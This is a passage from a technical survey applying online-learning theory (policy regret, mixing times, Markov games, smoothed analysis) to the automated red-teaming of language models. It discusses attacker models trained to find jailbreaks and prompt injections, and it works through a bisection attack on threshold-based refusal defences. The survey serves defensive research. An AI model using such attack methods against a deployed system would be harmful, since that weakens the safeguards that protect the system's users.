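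If the developer restarts the attacker at the start of every block, earlier blocks don't affect later ones. The second term of the bound disappears, and for a fixed block length policy regret grows only as √T. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 rounds of training to become effective. With two versions, EXP3 then needs about 970 restarts, or 970,000 rounds, to bring the average policy regret down to 0.1. The guarantee covers only attackers that restart, but people who attack the released model can build on everything they have learned.

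### Why the exponent is two-thirds

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, studied a learner that sees only the loss of its own choice and incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes that choice. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret much below order T<sup>2/3</sup> over T rounds. An attacker with a memory of one round can impose the extra loss, for example by exploiting a weakness that each version has only in its first round of use. A developer who keeps the same version avoids these switching losses, so they all count towards the learner's policy regret.

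In the construction, one version is better than the rest by a small gap ε. The losses of all the versions drift up and down together, so a developer who watches only one version cannot tell whether it is the better one. The gap shows up only when the developer switches versions and the loss jumps by slightly more or less than the drift would explain. Each switch gives a little evidence, and it takes roughly 1/ε² switches to find the better version.

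With a million rounds and a gap of 0.01, the developer needs about 10,000 changes, which add about 10,000 to the total loss. A developer who changes less often will probably use the wrong version for much of the run, losing 0.01 in each of those rounds, which also adds up to thousands. These figures leave out logarithmic factors and constants, but they show where T<sup>2/3</sup> comes from. A gap of T<sup>−1/3</sup> makes the loss from changing versions equal to the loss from using the wrong one.

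If the shared noise were independent from round to round, the developer could try each version for a long stretch and compare the averages, with very few changes. An ordinary random walk would hide the gap well, but over a long run it would drift outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues instead generate each round's value by adding a random step to the value from an earlier round, which they find by changing the last 1 in the round's binary number to 0. Round 12 (1100) builds on round 8 (1000), for example, and round 8 builds on the starting value. Each value is therefore the sum of at most about log<sub>2</sub> T random steps, which limits how far the noise drifts, and each change of version still reveals little about the gap.

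The explicit bound for k versions is k<sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup>/(100 log<sub>2</sub> T). With two versions and a million rounds, this is only about 6, so the theorem is much more useful for understanding how regret grows than for estimating its size in a particular run. If the learner can see every version's losses, regret grows only as √T even with switching costs, because the learner can compare versions without switching between them.

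*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) shows that with switching costs, k versions, and T much larger than k, the best possible regret is k<sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup>/(log(T/k))<sup>2/3</sup>, up to a constant factor. Simple blocks therefore give slightly more regret than necessary. Gan's algorithm changes versions at random times inside each block, at most four times, and gives more weight to losses observed just before and after a change, when the shared drift has changed little. The theorem assumes that the attacker fixes the losses in advance and adds only the cost of switching, so it doesn't extend this faster rate to every memory-bounded attacker.

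### Conversations as Markov games

So far, each round has been a single attack with no internal structure. A Markov game adds states. In each state, both players choose an action, and their actions determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. In red-teaming, an episode could be a conversation, where the state is what the two sides have written so far and the actions are their next messages. A policy specifies how a player acts in every state, and a Markov policy depends only on the current state.

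Even external regret can be hard to control here. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, consider a learner that sees the opponent's actions but not its policy. They construct a game with few states and actions in which the opponent follows one fixed policy that depends on the episode's history. Over K episodes of H steps each, the learner's regret is at least of order min(K, 2<sup>H</sup>). With 20 steps, the learner may need about a million episodes to make real progress. A similar bound holds if the opponent picks at random from only H Markov policies.

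Hedge avoids this problem if the developer treats each conversation as one round, but only if it is given the attacker's complete plan for that conversation. A transcript shows just one path through the plan. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, Liu, Wang and Jin obtain external regret of order √K against the best Markov policy. A developer who trains the attacker can nearly meet this condition by querying it about conversations that didn't happen, but a human red-teamer's policy stays hidden.

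Their algorithm may still be impractical to run. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm that always runs in polynomial time can achieve low regret in every such game. This holds even if the learner knows the rules of the game and the opponent chooses from a small known set of policies and reveals its choice each time.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies policy regret in Markov games. It counts memory differently from Arora and colleagues. Here, m = 1 means that the opponent responds only to the learner's current policy. In effect, the learner announces its policy before the opponent chooses, much as a developer publishes a model before outsiders attack it.

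With unlimited memory, the first-choice trap again forces policy regret to grow in proportion to T. Limiting the memory isn't enough if the opponent's way of responding can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, because regret can then grow exponentially with the number of policies it uses. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also require the opponent to be stationary, meaning it always responds to the same recent policies in the same way. An attacker in the middle of reinforcement learning is not stationary, since a defender that returned after 100,000 updates would meet a different attacker. An attacker that always trains from the same starting point for the same length of time would be stationary on average.

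Even a stationary opponent with m = 1 can force regret of order min(T, |Π|), where |Π| is the number of policies available to the learner. In the proof, the opponent responds in the same harmful way to every policy except one. The learner can find the exception only by trying the policies one after another, since the response to one gives no information about the response to any other. With two actions, ten states and five steps, there are 2<sup>50</sup> deterministic policies, or about a quadrillion. It doesn't help if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, because the learner needs to know how the opponent would have responded to a different policy.

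### Consistent attackers

To rule out such arbitrary responses, Nguyen-Tang and Arora introduce a consistency assumption. If two sequences of m learner policies prescribe the same behaviour in state s at step h, the opponent must respond to both sequences in the same way in that state at that step, even if the sequences differ elsewhere.

In the small game above, the learner then has to estimate only one response for each combination of step, state and action, which makes 100 in total. With S states, A learner actions and B opponent actions, policy regret against a consistent, stationary opponent with m = 1 is at most of order

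H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BT)

apart from logarithmic factors. For larger m, Nguyen-Tang and Arora again use blocks. The learner repeats a policy for m − 1 episodes and discards the data, then continues with the same policy and records the results. Policy regret still grows as √T, but the bound now also contains a factor of 1/√d*, where d* is roughly the smallest probability with which a policy reaches any state and action that it can reach at all. If some conversations come up only once in a million episodes, this factor is 1,000. They suspect that some dependence on d* is unavoidable but have no proof.

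Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for a self-interested opponent, but this is doubtful in a conversation of several turns. Suppose two defenders give the same reply to an opening message, but one is weak on chemistry and the other on malware. A good attacker would steer the first conversation towards chemistry and the second towards malware. Consistency forbids this, because the defenders behave identically at the point where the attacker has to choose. Reinforcement learning that rewards the attacker for the outcome of the whole conversation encourages this kind of planning.

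The assumption is more plausible for single-turn attacks. If the state is the seed prompt, a consistent attacker's rewrite of one seed depends only on how the defender handles rewrites of that seed. But an attacker model uses the same weights for all seeds, so learning from a defender's weakness on one seed will usually change how it rewrites others.

Approximate consistency is enough if the error is small. Nguyen-Tang and Arora allow the logarithm of the opponent's action probabilities to change by up to ζ, which adds a term of order ζT to the policy regret. The average regret therefore tends to zero only if ζ does. If an action is a whole message, small changes to each token also add up. Shifting the log-probability of each of 200 tokens by 0.01 in the same direction changes the probability of the message by a factor of about 7.

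Another obstacle is that the bounds grow with the number of states. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> prompts of 20 tokens. Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave open whether neural networks or other forms of approximation could remove the dependence on the number of states, and whether any algorithm with low policy regret can run efficiently.

### Adaptive preferences in assistance games

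An adaptive environment can cause problems even when the players want the same thing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who receive the same reward. In each round, the human has a preference that the assistant cannot see, and the assistant must infer what to do from the human's action. Regret compares their reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies for the same sequence of preferences.

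If the sequence is fixed in advance, both players can learn efficiently. Their total reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned, minus a regret term that grows as T<sup>3/4</sup>. The term grows only as √T if they agree beforehand on a code that links the human's actions to policies for the assistant. As with switching costs, the human's algorithm has to change policy rarely, because the assistant has to adjust after each change.

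These guarantees don't extend to preferences that depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance in that case. In red-teaming, the corresponding condition would be that the developer fixes the list of seed prompts before training. A curriculum that repeats the kinds of seed on which the defender has just failed would break this condition, even if no attacker rewrites the prompts.

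## Mixing assumptions and how fast the attacker forgets

A memory-bounded attacker forgets a defence completely after m rounds. An attacker that learns is more likely to forget gradually, if it forgets at all. Mixing assumptions cover gradual forgetting by defining the attacker's state as everything it carries from one round to the next. For an attacker model, the state includes its weights, any archive of prompts that worked before, and its context window. The defence changes this state each round. For example, a defender that always refuses role-play requests gradually moves the attacker's weights away from role-play.

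Suppose that two copies of the attacker start in different states and then face the same version of the defender. If the copies grow more alike every round, the attacker is forgetting where it started. Let d and d′ be two probability distributions over the attacker's state, and let dP<sub>i</sub> be the distribution one round after d when the developer uses version i. The attacker has mixing time τ if, for every version i and every pair d and d′,

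‖dP<sub>i</sub> − d′P<sub>i</sub>‖<sub>1</sub> ≤ e<sup>−1/τ</sup> ‖d − d′‖<sub>1</sub>

The distance ‖d − d′‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states, so it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. It falls to at most 37% of its starting value after τ rounds and to less than 1% after 5τ rounds. The attacker in the earlier example, which keeps its current attack with probability 1/2 and otherwise draws a new one, has τ = 1.44.

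An attacker can change constantly without mixing. If it cycles through ten prompts in a fixed order, two copies that start at different prompts will never use the same prompt at the same time.

### Online Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a Markov game with one player, the learner. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) lets an adversary choose a new reward function at every step. The transition probabilities stay fixed, and the learner knows them in advance. After each step the learner sees the whole reward function, including the rewards for actions it didn't take. One of the paper's examples is a shop manager who can predict demand but faces arbitrary changes in prices and storage costs.

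In red-teaming, the state would be the attacker's state, the actions would be versions of the defender, and the judge would set the rewards. The theorem's adversary is therefore the judge, whose scoring can change arbitrarily, and not the attacker. How the attacker adapts is part of the fixed environment, which the developer has to know.

With A actions and S states there are A<sup>S</sup> deterministic policies, far too many to treat each one as an expert. Even-Dar and colleagues instead run a separate algorithm like Hedge in every state, with the actions as its experts. Each algorithm learns from the long-run effect of an action, which is the total reward that follows it minus what the current policy earns on average over the same steps. Mixing keeps this difference below 3τ because the effect of one action fades. The algorithms change their choices slowly, so the distribution of states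 stays close to the current policy's long-run distribution.

Their theorem says that the learner's average reward over T steps falls short of the best fixed policy's by at most

4τ²√(ln A / T) + √(3τ ln A / T) + 4τ/T

The number of states doesn't appear in the bound. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) summarises the result as total regret of order τ²√(T ln A), and *Online learning with dynamics* (2020) recovers the same √T growth from a more general argument. The middle term looks too small as printed, because the algorithms receive values as large as 3τ, and multiplying the values by 3τ should multiply regret by 3τ, not √(3τ). The first term is larger with or without this correction.

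With 100 actions and a million steps, the bound is about 0.012 for τ = 1 and about 0.87 for τ = 10. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 0.87 is almost useless. Even-Dar and colleagues suggest that if some policies mix too slowly, the learner could be compared only with those that mix within a chosen time. In red-teaming, that would exclude any version of the model with a lasting effect on the attacker, which could include the best version.

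### When the attacker's way of learning also changes

An attacker's learning rule may change if the developer changes its training recipe or somebody publishes a new technique that makes old experience more useful. Yu and Mannor (2009), in *Online learning in Markov decision processes with arbitrarily changing rewards and transitions*, let both the rewards and the transitions change. According to Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, the resulting regret bound depends on how much the transitions vary and can grow in proportion to T.

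Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid this by requiring every transition rule that the adversary might use to mix with the same τ. The learner sees both the rule and the losses after each round. For a finite set of policies Π, expected regret is then at most

(4 + 2τ²)√(T ln|Π|) + ln|Π|

The comparison evaluates each policy on the states that policy would have reached, so it is closer to policy regret than to external regret.

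The algorithm is a lazy version of Hedge. In each round it usually keeps its current policy, and it draws a new one with probability at most √(ln|Π| / T). With 100 policies and a million rounds, it draws a new policy at most about once every 466 rounds on average. The first step of the proof analyzes a hypothetical setting where each policy has its own copy of the environment, so ordinary regret bounds apply. The second step bounds the difference between the learner's real state and the state it would have reached by using its current policy from the start.

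However, the theorem covers only an oblivious adversary. The attacker's state can change in response to the defence, but the rules for how it responds cannot depend on what the defender has done. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also left open whether an efficient algorithm exists for large policy classes. They found gaps in an earlier proof by Even-Dar and colleagues that had suggested none does. That proof assumes that the learner commits to a deterministic policy before seeing its current state.

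### Holding a version while the attacker settles

The block method for memory-bounded attackers also works for an attacker that follows a fixed, mixing rule. Suppose the developer has N versions and uses Hedge to choose one for each block of B rounds. To give Hedge the loss of every version, the developer makes N copies of the attacker at the start of each block and runs one against each version. The copy that faced the chosen version continues into the next block, and the developer discards the others.

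Hedge makes T/B choices, each with a total loss between 0 and B. Its external regret is therefore at most B√((T/B) ln N / 2) = √(BT ln N / 2).

For policy regret, the comparison is with a run that uses some version i throughout. In the real run, the copy that faces i starts the block in a state that other versions have shaped. After k rounds of i, the distance between its distribution and the one from the uninterrupted run is at most 2e<sup>−k/τ</sup>. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so the two expected losses differ by at most half that distance, e<sup>−k/τ</sup>. Adding these differences over a block gives less than τ. Over T/B blocks,

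policy regret ≤ √(BT ln N / 2) + τT/B

The judge and the seed prompts may change during the run, as long as the changes don't depend on the developer's choices. The best block length is 2(τ²T / ln N)<sup>1/3</sup>, which gives an average policy regret of at most 1.5(τ ln N / T)<sup>1/3</sup>. For a million rounds and 100 versions:

| Mixing time τ | Best block length | Bound on average policy regret |
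|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 558 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2,590 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 55,800 | 0.54 |

Once τ passes about 64,000, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. If τ grows by a factor of 100, the developer needs 100 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Because of the copies, a run of a million rounds also needs 100 million rounds of attack.

Lazy policy changes can do better than fixed blocks. At these settings with τ = 10, the bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues is 0.44 a round, but a simpler count suggests its factor of τ² is avoidable. Their algorithm changes policy at most about √(T ln N) times on average, and each change disturbs the attacker's state for about τ rounds. Counting the loss this way gives an average of about 0.03 a round.

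The definition of τ is also stricter than the block proof needs. Two attackers whose weights differ only in the last decimal place are in different states, at a distance of 2, even if they write the same prompts. The proof only needs their expected losses to approach each other. A developer could measure how quickly this happens by training two attacker checkpoints against the same frozen defender and tracking the gap between their attack success rates. One test can show that τ is large but not that it is small, because the bound depends on the slowest pair of checkpoints and the slowest version.

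### Archives, weights and publication

Suppose an attacker adds one successful prompt to its archive every round and picks its next attack at random from the whole archive. After t rounds, it takes about 1.7t more for the prompts from those rounds to fall to 37% of the archive. That is about 1,700 more rounds after the first 1,000 and about 170,000 after the first 100,000, so no fixed τ covers the whole run. The developer could make each block as long as all the earlier ones together, but would then change versions only about 20 times in a million rounds.

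Limiting the archive's size restores mixing in this simple case. If the archive holds n prompts and each new one replaces an old one at random, τ is about n. A size limit isn't enough if the attacker writes new prompts by modifying archived ones, because an idea can outlast the prompt that introduced it.

Weights that persist throughout training are harder to assess, but a KL penalty gives some reason to expect the attacker to forget. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimal attacker for a fixed defender under such a penalty. This attacker samples each prompt with probability proportional to the reference model's probability times e<sup>r/β</sup>, where r is the prompt's expected reward and β is the penalty's weight. The starting weights don't affect this optimum. Each idealised update with step size η multiplies the influence of the attacker's old log-probabilities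 by 1/(1 + ηβ), so τ is about 1/(ηβ) updates. Reducing β lets the attacker move further from the reference model but also makes it forget more slowly.

Real training can get stuck before it reaches the optimum. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender in alternation, and the attacker keeps its weights between phases. Their method compares several attempts at the same goal and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so a group whose attempts all score the same provides no learning signal. An attacker that has settled on one failing attack may therefore get little signal to move away from it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers tended to lose diversity during training and that two recent remedies didn't fix this. Two attackers that settle on different attacks could stay different for a long time.

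Publishing an attack can make mixing impossible. Suppose one version of the defender reveals a weakness that all the versions share, and someone posts the attack online. Unless every version eventually reveals that weakness, a public that knows the attack and one that doesn't will never become alike, whatever the developer does next. In the terms of *Learning in Online MDPs* (2021), the 2009 result requires every policy to lead to a single recurrent class, a set of states to which the process keeps returning. Here there are two such sets, one for each state of public knowledge.

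If the published attack adds 0.2 to every version's loss, a developer who released the revealing version can have policy regret of about 0.2 a round indefinitely. Training a new version that resists the attack would lower the loss, but the public would still know the attack. If every version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the attack each round, the process does mix, with τ of about 1,000, but it settles in the state where everyone knows the attack.

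### What experiments show about attackers' memory

No one appears to have published a measurement of a trained attacker's mixing time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *GPT-Red*. They trained an attacker at OpenAI to find prompt injections, instructions that cause a model to disobey its developer or user, and tested successive checkpoints of the attacker against earlier and later checkpoints of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, including the early ones, so the attacker had kept its ability to beat old defenders while learning to beat new ones.

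This is evidence against the loss of old skills, but mixing is a different property. Attackers could start in different states and all end up with the same complete set of skills, forgetting their starting points without losing any ability. To test for mixing, a developer would have to train two attackers against different early defenders, then train both against the same later one.

Wallace and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender. In early self-play experiments with only one defender, attackers often converged on a narrow set of attacks. The final system trains against many defenders, including past OpenAI models, so the attacker still earns rewards for attacks that work on old models. This should lead the attacker to use a wider range of attacks, but it also discourages it from forgetting old ones.

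Research on ordinary language models suggests the same. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting of earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning does when models are trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use. If the result carries over to attackers, reinforcement learning may preserve old attacks longer than supervised training would. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody has yet quantified how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on the similarity between old and new tasks. A developer therefore can't look up a plausible τ for a defence that changes by a given amount.

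### Making the attacker forget

A developer can force mixing by resetting the attacker. Suppose that after each round, with probability ρ, the attacker returns to a fixed checkpoint with an empty archive and a fresh optimiser. Two copies of the attacker that reset together become identical, so each round multiplies the distance between their distributions by at most 1 − ρ. τ is therefore at most 1/ρ, however the attacker learns between resets.

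Frequent resets prevent the attacker from finding attacks that take a long time to develop. With ρ = 1/1,000, an attack that takes 5,000 uninterrupted rounds to develop can appear in less than 1% of rounds. To reach τ = 10, the developer would have to restart the attacker about every ten rounds, which would leave it almost untrained.

Scheduled resets make better use of the same training time than random resets. As before, a restart at the beginning of every block removes the second term of the bound. With 1,000-round blocks, 100 versions and a million rounds, average policy regret is at most 0.048, compared with 0.25 for random resets averaging 1,000 rounds apart. The developer must choose the checkpoint that the attacker is reset to before the run starts, because resetting to the most successful recent attacker would bring back the history that the reset was supposed to remove.

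Yun and colleagues reset the attacker on a schedule. After a set number of steps, they fine-tune the defender to refuse the successful prompts collected so far, return the attacker to its reference model and clear its replay buffer, the store of past attempts that it learns from. They keep the collected prompts, but only the defender learns from them. They run five rounds by default, and in their experiments the diversity of the prompts stopped increasing after that.

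Yun and colleagues compared this method, which resets the attacker and updates the defender, with GFlowNet, which trains an attacker to produce varied prompts against a fixed defender. Attacks from the method with resets succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a defender trained on prompts from the method with resets. The resets and extra defender training added about 6% to training time. Both methods used the same number of attack attempts, so each restarted attacker had only a fraction of the training that one continuous attacker would get. Because the method both updates the defender and resets the attacker, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reset. For the final evaluation, Yun and colleagues trained an attacker on the prompts from all the rounds, which gave it the memory of earlier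 rounds that the restarted attackers lacked.

A developer could also bring in a new attacker that has already trained elsewhere. Bullwinkel and colleagues begin joint training with an attacker that was first trained against a frozen model. Resetting the attacker to that checkpoint would preserve its general skill and remove only what it had learned about the current defender. Knowledge of a specific defender can matter. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, attacks that succeeded on one did not always work on the others.

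Resets are awkward for Self-RedTeam because one set of weights plays both roles, so resetting the attacker would also reset the defender.

### Retraining when the data remember

Performative prediction is the study of models that change the data they later receive. For example, when a bank changes its credit model, applicants may change how they use their credit cards. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) adds memory to this problem: a fixed rule determines the next data distribution from the current model and the previous distribution. A developer who keeps retraining the defender on the latest attacks is in a similar position.

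Brown and colleagues assume that changing the previous distribution and the model changes the next distribution by at most ε times the sum of the two changes. They measure distance between distributions by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other, so nearly identical attackers count as close. If ε is less than 1 and the model stays fixed, the data settle into one long-run distribution. Here ε corresponds to e<sup>−1/τ</sup>, so ε = 0.9 gives a τ of about 9.5.

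Their assumption also limits how much the attacker's response can change when the model changes. Mixing sets no such limit, so a mixing attacker may use completely different attacks against two almost identical defenders, provided that it forgets its earlier state.

Repeated retraining converges if ε(1 + κ) is less than 1, where κ is the ratio of the fastest rate at which the loss's gradient can change to the loss's minimum curvature. Since κ is at least 1, ε must be below 1/2. Brown and colleagues show why with an example in which the model is a single number, θ, and the data are a single number, d. The loss is (d − θ)², and the next value of d is 1 + εd + εθ. Retraining sets θ equal to the latest d, so each new θ is 1 plus 2ε times the previous one. θ settles at 5 when ε = 0.4, but it grows without limit when ε = 0.6 because each change is 1.2 times as large as the last.

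In the second case, the effect of the starting value still fades quickly, shrinking by 40% every round when θ is held fixed. Retraining fails because the data respond too strongly to each new model. Similarly, in the best-response loop between Strict and Lenient, the attacker remembers only one round, yet the players never settle.

Waiting for the data to settle before each retraining doesn't relax the condition. The long-run distributions of two models can differ by ε/(1 − ε) times the distance between the models, and retraining can multiply that difference by κ. The combined factor, κε/(1 − ε), is below 1 only when ε(1 + κ) is below 1. In the example with ε = 0.6, waiting makes each change to the model 1.5 times as large as the last. Hedge doesn't need this condition because its guarantee concerns average loss over a finite set of versions and doesn't require the choices to converge.

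A population can also forget completely without meeting the condition on ε. Brown and colleagues describe k groups that receive news at different speeds, so the slowest responds to the model from k − 1 rounds earlier. Jailbreakers who use guides of different ages would behave similarly. After k rounds with the same model, every group is responding to it, but a single round may not bring two populations closer. Retraining can still converge in this case, but showing this requires a separate proof. In simulations of loan applications with three groups, retraining every round converged in fewer rounds, while waiting for all three groups to catch up took fewer retrainings when responses were weak or moderate.

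Even if retraining converges, the final model may not have the lowest long-run loss. The bound on its distance from the best model grows without limit as ε approaches 1. The theorem also requires a loss with a single minimum and steady curvature around it, and neural network losses generally don't have these properties. Brown and colleagues acknowledge there is no clear way to check whether a fixed response rule exists in practice, or to measure how sensitive it is.

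*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a learner in this setting has an advantage over one in ordinary reinforcement learning, because each deployment provides samples from the current data. A developer can use those samples to score many versions of the model at once, but only on the current attacks.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the assumption of forgetting and lets the data depend on every model released so far. It calls a sequence of models stable if no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. External regret uses the same comparison, so stability doesn't guarantee low policy regret.

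## Limits on the set of attacks that make learning possible

Hedge's regret bound contains ln N, where N is the number of versions of the defender. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 2<sup>128 billion</sup> possible settings, so ln N is about 89 billion. The bound on average regret therefore stays above 0.1 for the first 4.4 trillion rounds.

Counting settings is too pessimistic, because many of them behave identically. Suppose the defender only has to comply with or refuse each prompt, and loses 1 for the wrong choice. If the developer knew all T prompts in advance, two settings that make the same choices on them could count as one. That leaves at most 2<sup>T</sup> settings, which is still too many, because with N = 2<sup>T</sup> Hedge's bound is 0.59 a round, while tossing a coin loses only 0.5 a round on average. Getting a useful bound requires restricting the defences so that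 they can produce fewer patterns of choices. Even then, the attacker may have too much freedom in choosing the prompts for the defender to learn.

### Bisecting a line

Suppose every prompt has a danger score between 0 and 1, and each version of the defender refuses prompts that score at or above its threshold. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on T prompts they produce at most T + 1 patterns of refusals, because the pattern depends only on where the threshold falls among the scores. If the developer knew the scores of the next 10,000 prompts, Hedge could use one threshold for each pattern, and its regret would be at most about 215, or 0.02 per round.

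The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how varied these patterns can be. A set of defences shatters a group of prompts if, for every way of labelling them "comply" or "refuse", some defence in the set produces those labels. The set's VC dimension is the size of the largest group it can shatter. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. They can shatter a single prompt but not two, because no threshold refuses the lower-scoring prompt and complies with the higher-scoring one. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning when the prompts come independently from a fixed distribution.

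It isn't enough when an attacker chooses the prompts. The standard theory also lets the attacker choose the judge's verdict on each prompt. In the following attack, some threshold always agrees with every verdict:

1. Keep track of the interval of thresholds that agree with all the verdicts so far, starting with 0 to 1.
2. Send a prompt whose score is the midpoint of the interval.
3. Work out how likely the defender is to refuse. If the chance is at least half, the verdict is "harmless", and otherwise it is "harmful".
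4. Keep the half of the interval that agrees with the verdict, and go back to step 2.

Four rounds against an invented defender might go like this:

| Round | Possible thresholds | Prompt's score | Chance of refusal | Verdict | Chance of error |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | harmless | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 | harmful | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | harmless | 0.5 |
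| 4 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.2 | harmful | 0.8 |

The defender makes 2.6 errors on average, while a threshold of 0.65 would have made none. Whatever learning method the defender uses, its chance of error is at least 1/2 in every round, so its regret after T rounds is at least T/2.

The attacker does not need to watch the defender. It could toss a coin for each verdict before training starts, and the defender would still be wrong half the time. The coin tosses determine a correct threshold that the attacker knows and the defender has to discover. The errors come from the attacker's freedom to place each prompt exactly, which an oblivious attacker also has.

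The Littlestone dimension measures how long an attack of this kind can last. The attack forms a tree, with the first prompt at the root and two branches at each prompt, one for each verdict. The set of defences shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to the end of a branch, some defence agrees with all the verdicts along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the set can shatter. For thresholds on a line it is infinite, because the attacker can always halve the interval again. If the dimension is a finite number L, the best possible regret grows as √(LT), up to a constant factor.

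If a score can take only n values, the Littlestone dimension of thresholds is log<sub>2</sub> n, so an attacker can bisect a 16-bit score for 16 rounds. But a real defender has many boundaries to learn, such as how much detail to give about each of several hundred chemicals, and the attacker can bisect them one after another.

### Smooth attackers

The attack fails if the attacker can't choose prompts precisely enough. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) requires the attacker to draw each prompt from a σ-smooth distribution, meaning that the probability of choosing a prompt from any set A is at most 1/σ times the probability of A under a uniform distribution. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the uniform distribution with any base distribution that the learner can sample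 from. If σ = 1, the attacker has to draw from the base distribution itself, and as σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears. Neither paper restricts the judge's verdicts.

The idea comes from Spielman and Teng's explanation of why the simplex method, an optimisation algorithm, is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on specially built inputs. A little randomness in the input makes such slow runs very unlikely.

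On the line of danger scores, with a uniform base distribution and σ = 0.01, the attacker must draw each prompt from a distribution that covers at least 1% of the line. It can bisect normally for the first six rounds, which reduce the interval to about 1.6% of the line. Once the interval has shrunk to 0.1%, each prompt has at most a 10% chance of landing inside it.

According to *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020), regret against an oblivious smooth attacker is at most of order √(dT ln(T/σ)), where d is the VC dimension. The usual proof of such a bound compares each prompt with an independent copy. But a smooth attacker can also be adaptive, and then swapping one prompt for its copy changes all the later ones. The proof has to cover about 2<sup>T</sup> possible sequences and gives no useful bound.

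Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty solve this with a coupling, a way of generating two random processes together so that one can stand in for the other. Block and colleagues give a shorter version. In each round:

1. Draw k prompts from the base distribution.
2. Keep each one with probability σ times the ratio of the attacker's probability for that prompt to the base probability. Smoothness ensures that this number is never above 1.
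3. If any prompts remain, pick one at random as the attack. Otherwise, draw the attack directly from the attacker's distribution.

The attack has exactly the distribution that the attacker chose. Each prompt survives step 2 with an overall probability of σ, so the chance that none survive is (1 − σ)<sup>k</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−σk</sup>. With σ = 0.01 and k = 2,000, the chance that this happens in any of 10,000 rounds is about 0.00002. Otherwise, all 10,000 attacks belong to a pool of 20 million independent draws from the base distribution. Only the proof uses this pool, so nobody has to generate it in practice.

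The developer runs Hedge on a finite set of stand-ins for the defences, chosen so that every defence has a stand-in that disagrees with it on at most a share ε of prompts from the base distribution. The developer's regret is then at most Hedge's regret on the stand-ins plus the number of attacks on which the best defence disagrees with its own stand-in. That number is at most the number of such disagreements in the whole pool, because the pool includes the attacks. Ordinary statistics can bound the pool's count because its prompts are independent.

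For thresholds with σ = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the developer could space the stand-in thresholds a millionth apart. Hedge's regret on a million thresholds is at most 263. Each gap between neighbouring thresholds contains an average of 20 prompts from the pool, and there is about a 99% chance that every gap contains fewer than 50. Total regret is therefore at most about 313, or 0.03 a round, compared with at least 0.5 a round when the red team can bisect freely. Reducing σ to 0.0001 and making the gaps 100 times smaller raises the bound only to about 360.

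For any set of defences with VC dimension d, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty prove that regret is at most of order

**√(Td ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ))**

apart from even smaller logarithmic factors. They also prove that the dependence on ln(1/σ) is unavoidable. If the attacker divides the line into 1/σ equal cells and always draws uniformly from a single cell, it is smooth but can still bisect the list of cells.

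These bounds limit external regret, not policy regret. They also depend on the VC dimension d, which smoothness does not reduce. A standard neural network's VC dimension is usually at least on the order of its number of weights, so for a defender with 8 billion weights, the bound becomes useful only after trillions of rounds. The theorem is much more useful when only a small part of the defender is trained. For example, a linear classifier that uses 99 numbers from a frozen model to decide whether to refuse has a VC dimension of 100.

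The developer also has to know the base distribution. Block and colleagues show that without this knowledge an attacker can force regret of T/2 on thresholds for up to 1/σ rounds. If the developer has a finite list of M candidates for the base, running Hedge over them adds only about √(T ln M) to the regret. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, find that not knowing the base also makes learning harder for learners that predict probabilities, even though the outcomes in their setting follow one of the learner's candidate models.

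### What fast algorithms can achieve

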